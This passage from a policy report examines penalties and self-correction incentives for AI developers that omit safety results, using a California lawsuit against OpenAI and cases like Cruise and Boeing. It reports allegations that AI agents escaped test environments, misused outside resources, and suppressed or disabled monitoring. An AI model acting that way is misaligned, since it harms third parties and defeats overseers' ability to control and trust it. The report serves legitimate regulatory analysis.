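| Reopened review | Officials reconsider whatever they decided on the strength of the summary | Yes, with new requests or its own tests | Hardly, because officials approve nothing before release |
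| Loss of the benefit of the doubt | Officials stop taking the company's later filings on trust | Yes, informally | Yes, informally, but with little power to see more |
| Fine | The company pays a penalty | Yes | Yes, if the Attorney General sues |
| Restriction or withdrawal | The company limits the product or takes it off the market | Yes | Only with a court order under other laws |
| Prosecution | A criminal court tries the company or its staff | No | Not under SB 53 |

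### Corrections and reopened reviews

A correction is enough when the omission was an honest mistake and nobody had yet acted on the summary. The AI Office can ask for one without accusing anyone, because the Code of Practice obliges a developer to revise its Model Report when its reasons for releasing the model no longer hold. The revised document should show what changed, because people who read the first version will go on believing it if the developer replaces it without notice.

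Correcting a page doesn't undo a decision that officials based on the old version. If the AI Office had decided not to test the model because it solved only nine tasks, it would have to reconsider that decision in light of the score of 60. Drug and aviation regulators can reconsider an approval when they find an omission. AI regulators in Brussels and Sacramento gave no approval, so they would reopen a review by asking new questions about a model that people are already using.

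### Losing the benefit of the doubt

The US Food and Drug Administration has a formal procedure for a company it no longer trusts. In the late 1980s, investigators found that some makers of generic drugs had bribed FDA staff or submitted fraudulent data. A few had even tested the original brand-name drug and presented the results as their own product's. The FDA responded in 1991 with what is now known as the Application Integrity Policy, which works roughly as follows:

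1. The FDA finds that a company has made untrue statements of material fact, or committed similar wrongs, in a way that raises a significant question about the reliability of its data.
2. The agency stops the scientific review of the company's pending applications. It can limit this to applications that depend on a particular factory or laboratory.
3. The company identifies everyone involved and removes them from work that affects its FDA filings. It also pays for a credible internal review, normally led by an outside consultant, to find every other instance.
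4. The company commits itself in writing to a corrective plan. The FDA inspects the results and resumes its review once it is satisfied that the data are valid.

In 2009 the FDA applied the policy to Ranbaxy, the company Dinesh Thakur had reported, for applications that relied on data from its factory at Paonta Sahib in India. Ranbaxy had to show which studies from the factory were sound, rather than the FDA having to prove that every one was false.

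Drug companies fear the policy because they can't sell a new product until the FDA has reviewed it. A suspended review delays those sales, and the company has to do most of the work to end the suspension. An AI developer would keep selling its model during a suspended review. The AI Office could still copy part of the policy by demanding transcripts with every later report, choosing the samples itself and asking for an outside review of the developer's earlier filings. It could also stop accepting Model Reports up to 15 business days late, since the Code allows this delay only when the office believes the developer is acting in good faith.

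### Fines under the AI Act and SB 53

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, but the maximum is the same whether it supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, ignored a request for information, refused access to a model or broke the Act's substantive rules. A company therefore can't lower its maximum fine by hiding a breach.

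Before fining the company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. It must then consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under the Code. The company can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the severity of the violation. The Attorney General can seek it when a large developer fails to file a compliant document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report a safety incident or breaks its own framework. New York's RAISE Act also allows up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for later ones.

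A $1 million penalty is only 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest developer that California counts as large, and a much smaller share for the biggest. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. If that is right, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

The number of violations could matter more than the limit on each. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them. If the biology developer omitted the score of 60 from a report that its framework required, the state might allege a non-compliant document, a misleading statement and a breach of the framework, with penalties of up to $3 million in total. A court might instead treat all three as a single violation. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three breaches, and even if the state adopted all three allegations and won, the maximum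 would also be about $3 million.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have allowed fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and 30 per cent for later violations. These fines would have applied to violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If the computing power cost $1 billion, the first fine could have reached $100 million.

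The difference from Europe is just as large. A developer with annual turnover of $20 billion could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, equal to the maximum fines for 600 violations in California. The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for a missing paragraph, but unlike Californian officials relying on SB 53 alone, its officials can threaten a fine large enough to matter to a company of that size.

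### Restricting or withdrawing a model

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, whereas a fine alone leaves the model on the market. It can also ask the provider to take steps to comply with its duties or, if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with these requests.

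The Commission may begin with a structured dialogue. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, for instance by switching off web search for biology questions, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This would often be better than withdrawing the model, because customers who depend on it for ordinary work could keep using it.

Withdrawal makes sense if the omitted result removes the reason for believing that the model is safe, but much less sense as a punishment for bad paperwork. If the biology developer had hidden the 60 solved tasks, but new tests showed that its safeguards stopped anyone from getting the dangerous answers, the AI Office could fine the developer heavily and leave the model on the market.

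SB 53 gives California no comparable power. To change how a developer operates, the Attorney General has to persuade a judge to order it, usually under a different law.

### California v. OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The case arose from the July attack on Hugging Face. Much of it concerns what OpenAI told the public and the state about the safety of its tests.

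#### What the state alleges

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had suitable safeguards throughout development. According to the state, OpenAI said that its monitoring was robust, that its research environments were secure enough to hold its models, and that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight.

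The state calls these assurances misleading. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. According to the state, OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

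The state also objects that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections during training and experiments. This point is weaker by itself, because testers often need the safeguards off to measure what a model can do. The practice becomes dangerous when the test environment fails to contain the model, so the state's best evidence of deception would be a confident public statement about containment alongside internal messages showing that staff knew the confidence was unwarranted.

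#### More than 80 incidents

According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta publicly called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

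The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, in *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, adds that the state contrasts this number with the 27 incidents OpenAI had disclosed publicly. If both figures use the same definition, the public had heard about no more than a third of the incidents. But a company might count every unauthorized connection when it answers a subpoena and publish only the cases that affected someone outside the company. To judge whether the selection was fair or misleading, an official would need both lists, with the dates and the company's reason for omitting each missing incident.

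#### The subpoenas

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI promised to provide information about the incident and its response. Less than seven weeks later, the state accused the company of thwarting the investigation.

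Investigators subpoenaed the underlying record, but the state alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents" it knew of. According to the state, OpenAI's answers consisted of some public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that summarized selected incidents at a high level.

OpenAI disputes this, saying it was transparent with the Attorney General and answered his requests, according to TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı*. Companies often hand over documents in stages and argue about confidentiality, so a thin response after a few weeks isn't proof of obstruction. The exact wording of the subpoenas also matters, as it does with the AI Office's requests.

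The state could have asked a court to enforce its subpoenas. By filing a full lawsuit, it can also use the ordinary tools of civil litigation, such as demanding documents and questioning employees under oath. OpenAI can object, but a judge will decide the dispute.

#### Why the state used older laws

The complaint's caption lists two laws, California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53, and International Business Times UK also describes only two claims, neither of them under SB 53. The state could still cite a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice under the unfair competition claim.

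SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), but it fits these facts badly. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state had already concluded that the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the act's threshold for reporting an incident. The act's ban on misleading statements is limited mainly to catastrophic risk, but the unfair competition law isn't, so the state can use it to challenge a general assurance that tests are secure.

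The older law also gives the state better remedies. California wants court orders that change OpenAI's practices, and it wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The civil penalties it seeks are only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but courts can count a very large number of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, including its failure to disclose serious risks. The penalty was $1,250 for each of about 242,000 violations.

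In its nuisance claim, the state argues that unsafe testing endangers the public and that this harm outweighs any social value the testing has. The claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI said, so if the state wins on it alone, the judgment will do little to clarify when a safety statement is misleading.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He described an "extensive and transparent effort" since July that included detailed technical reports, independent reports and stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said OpenAI would keep working constructively with the Attorney General.

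Other developers have had similar incidents, which may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. This is a weaker answer to the charge of misleading the public, because even if several companies had leaky test environments, each could still describe its own accurately.

The state has not proved any of its allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Bonta discussed the lawsuit again in his weekly newsletter a few days after filing it, but *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 23 November 2026) mentions no further filing.

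### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

The OpenAI case may take years. An earlier California case, about a driverless car, took just over 13 months from the omission to the final penalty.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

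Cruise met several regulators the day after the crash. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then, according to a later inquiry by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired. The company's representatives planned to show officials the full video without explaining it. Internet problems interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also sent two written reports to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, the first a day after the crash and the second ten days after the crash, and both described the collision but left out the dragging.

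California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) let Cruise continue carrying passengers in driverless cars. This was understandable on the facts it had, because another driver had caused the first impact and the robotaxi had apparently braked. But the robotaxi had then moved again, dragging a person underneath it, which would have shown officials that the software could fail to recognize someone under the car. The DMV said it learned of this second movement from another government agency, and it obtained the complete footage 11 days after the crash. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video at the first meeting.

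On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later and then recalled 950 cars to change their software. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine senior staff and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

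The fines came later and totaled about $2.1 million, which was small next to the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into Cruise. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA, which also put the company under closer supervision for at least two years. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it kept to certain conditions for three years. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

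Losing its permits clearly hurt Cruise more than the fines did. The omission alone does not explain Cruise's collapse, because General Motors also cited growing competition and the cost of expanding the service. But a company that can't operate without a permit has a strong reason to keep the regulator's trust.

The case also shows that officials given raw material may miss the decisive seconds of a video if nobody tells them where to look. An AI developer could create the same problem by giving the AI Office 6,000 transcripts without mentioning the 600 that matter. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and didn't find that staff had set out to deceive officials. The company later admitted to prosecutors more serious misconduct than Quinn Emanuel had found.

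### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's omission led to far more deaths, and the prosecution that followed ended without a conviction. The omission concerned MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots.

Boeing first designed MCAS to work only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. During development, its engineers extended the software to much lower speeds, including those just after take-off. A group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for deciding what training pilots needed. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled this group about the change.

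The group had no test programme of its own that would have exposed the change, so it relied on Boeing's description. It believed that ordinary flights would almost never trigger MCAS, and in 2017 it removed all mention of the software from its published report on training. US airlines then left MCAS out of their manuals and courses. Pilots of older 737s could qualify for the new plane with a short computer course and no time in a simulator. Boeing had a commercial reason to want this, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training.

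On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The FAA's training group learned only afterwards that the software operated at low speeds. The FAA sent airlines emergency instructions but let the MAX keep flying. In March 2019, MCAS contributed in the same way to an Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the MAX. The FAA's grounding lasted 20 months.

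Other Boeing employees had told FAA staff who dealt with the plane's airworthiness about the wider use of MCAS, but the people deciding on training didn't know. An AI developer that reports a result to one government office could likewise leave another uninformed, particularly in California, where one office receives the confidential summaries and another enforces the law.

#### The prosecution

In January 2021 federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. The total also included $500 million for victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. In 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, one of the two technical pilots and the only person prosecutors charged. The same year, Boeing paid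 the Securities and Exchange Commission $200 million to settle claims that, after the crashes, it had misled investors about the plane's safety.

In 2024 the Department of Justice concluded that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In 2025 prosecutors made a new agreement under which Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion and avoid a conviction. The judge dismissed the charge that November. He wrote that he didn't think the dismissal served the public interest but that he lacked the authority to refuse it. Families of the victims challenged the dismissal on appeal.

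The sums show that an omission can be extremely expensive. The outcome gives less reason to hope that prison will deter people from hiding safety results. Prosecutors had to prove what one employee knew and intended, when others in the same large organisation had told other officials the truth. Many people also handle an AI company's summary, so a similar case would probably be just as difficult.

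#### The 2020 disclosure law

Congress changed the disclosure rules before the prosecution ended. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, a company applying for approval of a new airliner must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. For any system that can change the plane's flight path or airspeed without a command from the pilots, this expressly includes how the system works and how it can fail. The company must also pass on relevant information it discovers later.

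The FAA can fine a company up to $1 million for each knowing violation. That is the same figure as in SB 53, but the FAA can also refuse to approve the plane.

The most useful part of the law for AI regulators is its specific description of what the company must report. The phrase "software that can move the controls by itself" makes it hard for Boeing to argue that such software isn't relevant. A comparable AI rule could require developers to report any test in which a model left its test environment, disabled monitoring or solved a task on a specified list of dangerous tasks.

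### Do severe penalties encourage candour?

A penalty discourages a deliberate omission if the expected fine exceeds the expected gain. Suppose that hiding a result saves a developer $10 million by avoiding a delay, and that officials have a 35 per cent chance of discovering it. The fine must be more than about $28.6 million ($10 million ÷ 0.35) to outweigh the gain. One SB 53 penalty of $1 million would cost the developer only $350,000 on average. A fine of $600 million, the EU maximum for a developer with turnover of $20 billion, would be large enough even if officials caught one such omission in 50.

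Higher fines and more checking help reduce deliberate omissions, but the same fines also apply to developers who are trying to be open. A developer that writes "the model solved nine of 150 tasks" risks a fine if the number is wrong. It can reduce that risk by writing "the model showed limited ability", which gives officials almost nothing to disprove.

Suppose a detailed summary contains 50 figures, each with a 2 per cent chance of an honest error. On average, one figure will be wrong. If the developer had to pay $1 million for every wrong figure, regardless of the reason, its expected penalty would be $1 million. Cutting the summary to five figures would reduce that to $100,000, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the shorter version.

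There is some evidence that companies react like this. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk studied 827 cases between 1996 and 2005 in which shareholders sued American companies over their disclosures. After the lawsuits, the companies tended to give investors less information. The study covers voluntary financial disclosures, so the effect should be weaker where the law prescribes what a disclosure must contain.

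The OpenAI case could have a similar effect on what AI developers publish voluntarily. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. He also cites a research report from a month later in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. These disclosures are among the most useful a developer can make to the public, and the state has every right to quote them, but a competitor's lawyers may conclude it is safer not to publish such findings.

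It would be better to penalize vagueness as well than to be lenient about half-truths. If the law requires developers to report the score, the number of attempts and the settings for every test of a serious risk, a developer that writes only "limited ability" has broken the rule and gains nothing by being vague. SB 53 instead punishes misleading statements but leaves the contents of a summary so open that a vague one may comply.

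Penalties should also distinguish between an error and a decision to mislead. SB 53 helps by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest mistake in one of the 50 figures should usually bring no penalty. The EU can fine a company for negligence alone, but it must consider how serious the infringement is. If the Commission published examples of what it considers a minor error, developers would have less reason to fear reporting details.

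### The case for protecting prompt self-correction

A developer is often the first to discover an omission. It then has to choose between reporting the omission and hoping that nobody notices, and very severe penalties can discourage it from reporting.

Suppose the fine is $10 million whether the developer confesses or officials find the omission, and the chance that they find it is 35 per cent. Staying silent has an expected cost of $3.5 million, compared with $10 million for confessing, so the developer keeps quiet. If the fine for a prompt confession is $1 million, confessing is cheaper whenever the chance of discovery is above 10 per cent. The discount works because the full fine is high. A developer facing a maximum fine of $1 million and little chance of discovery gains little from a discount.

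In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency offered fixed penalties to chemical companies that searched their files and handed over what they should have reported earlier. American law requires companies to tell the agency immediately about evidence that a chemical poses a substantial risk, and at the time they could be fined up to $25,000 a day for failing to do so. Under the offer, the penalty was $6,000 for most studies, and no company would pay more than $1 million in total.

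More than 100 companies joined and submitted over 10,000 studies and reports. At the lower rate, a company reached the cap on its total penalty after 167 studies, and every further one was free, so it had good reason to submit everything it had. Some of the material was surely trivial. Still, the response suggests that companies had left a great deal unreported under the threat of large daily fines, and that a predictable penalty led them to submit much of it.

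Under a permanent policy in the United States, an airline that finds it has broken a safety rule can generally avoid a civil penalty if it tells the FAA promptly, before the agency learns of the violation by other means. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the airline has to stop it at once and fix the cause.

AI developers already correct some of their documents without such protection, as Anthropic did within days for several of its system cards. A formal rule would matter most when the omission is embarrassing. The rule could protect a developer that reports an omission within, say, five business days of discovering it, gives the regulator the missing result and its records, and publishes the correction as prominently as the original claim.

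Developers could treat the rule as permission to release a model first and disclose omitted results later. The biology developer could leave out the 60 solved tasks, sell the model for a month, and then claim to have just found the score. The protection should therefore cover a result only if the people responsible for the summary did not know about it when they filed the summary and had made a reasonable effort to find it. Dated test logs and earlier drafts would help officials check this. A developer that knowingly omitted a result but disclosed it before anyone asked might get a smaller fine, but not immunity.

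Promptly disclosing an omission may protect a developer from a fine, but the AI Office should still be able to restrict the model if the missing result shows that it is dangerous. Some developers will stay silent for fear of losing the model, however much the fine is reduced, so officials will have to find those omissions themselves.

SB 53 does not explicitly reward self-correction. Its penalties depend on the severity of the violation, so a court could reduce the penalty for a company that came forward quickly, but the company can't be sure of that when it decides whether to call the regulator. The Attorney General could provide some certainty without new legislation by publishing a policy on when the office will not seek a penalty. In Europe, the Commission must already consider how long an infringement lasted, so a developer that corrects its Model Report after four days has a better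 case for a small fine than one that waits four months.
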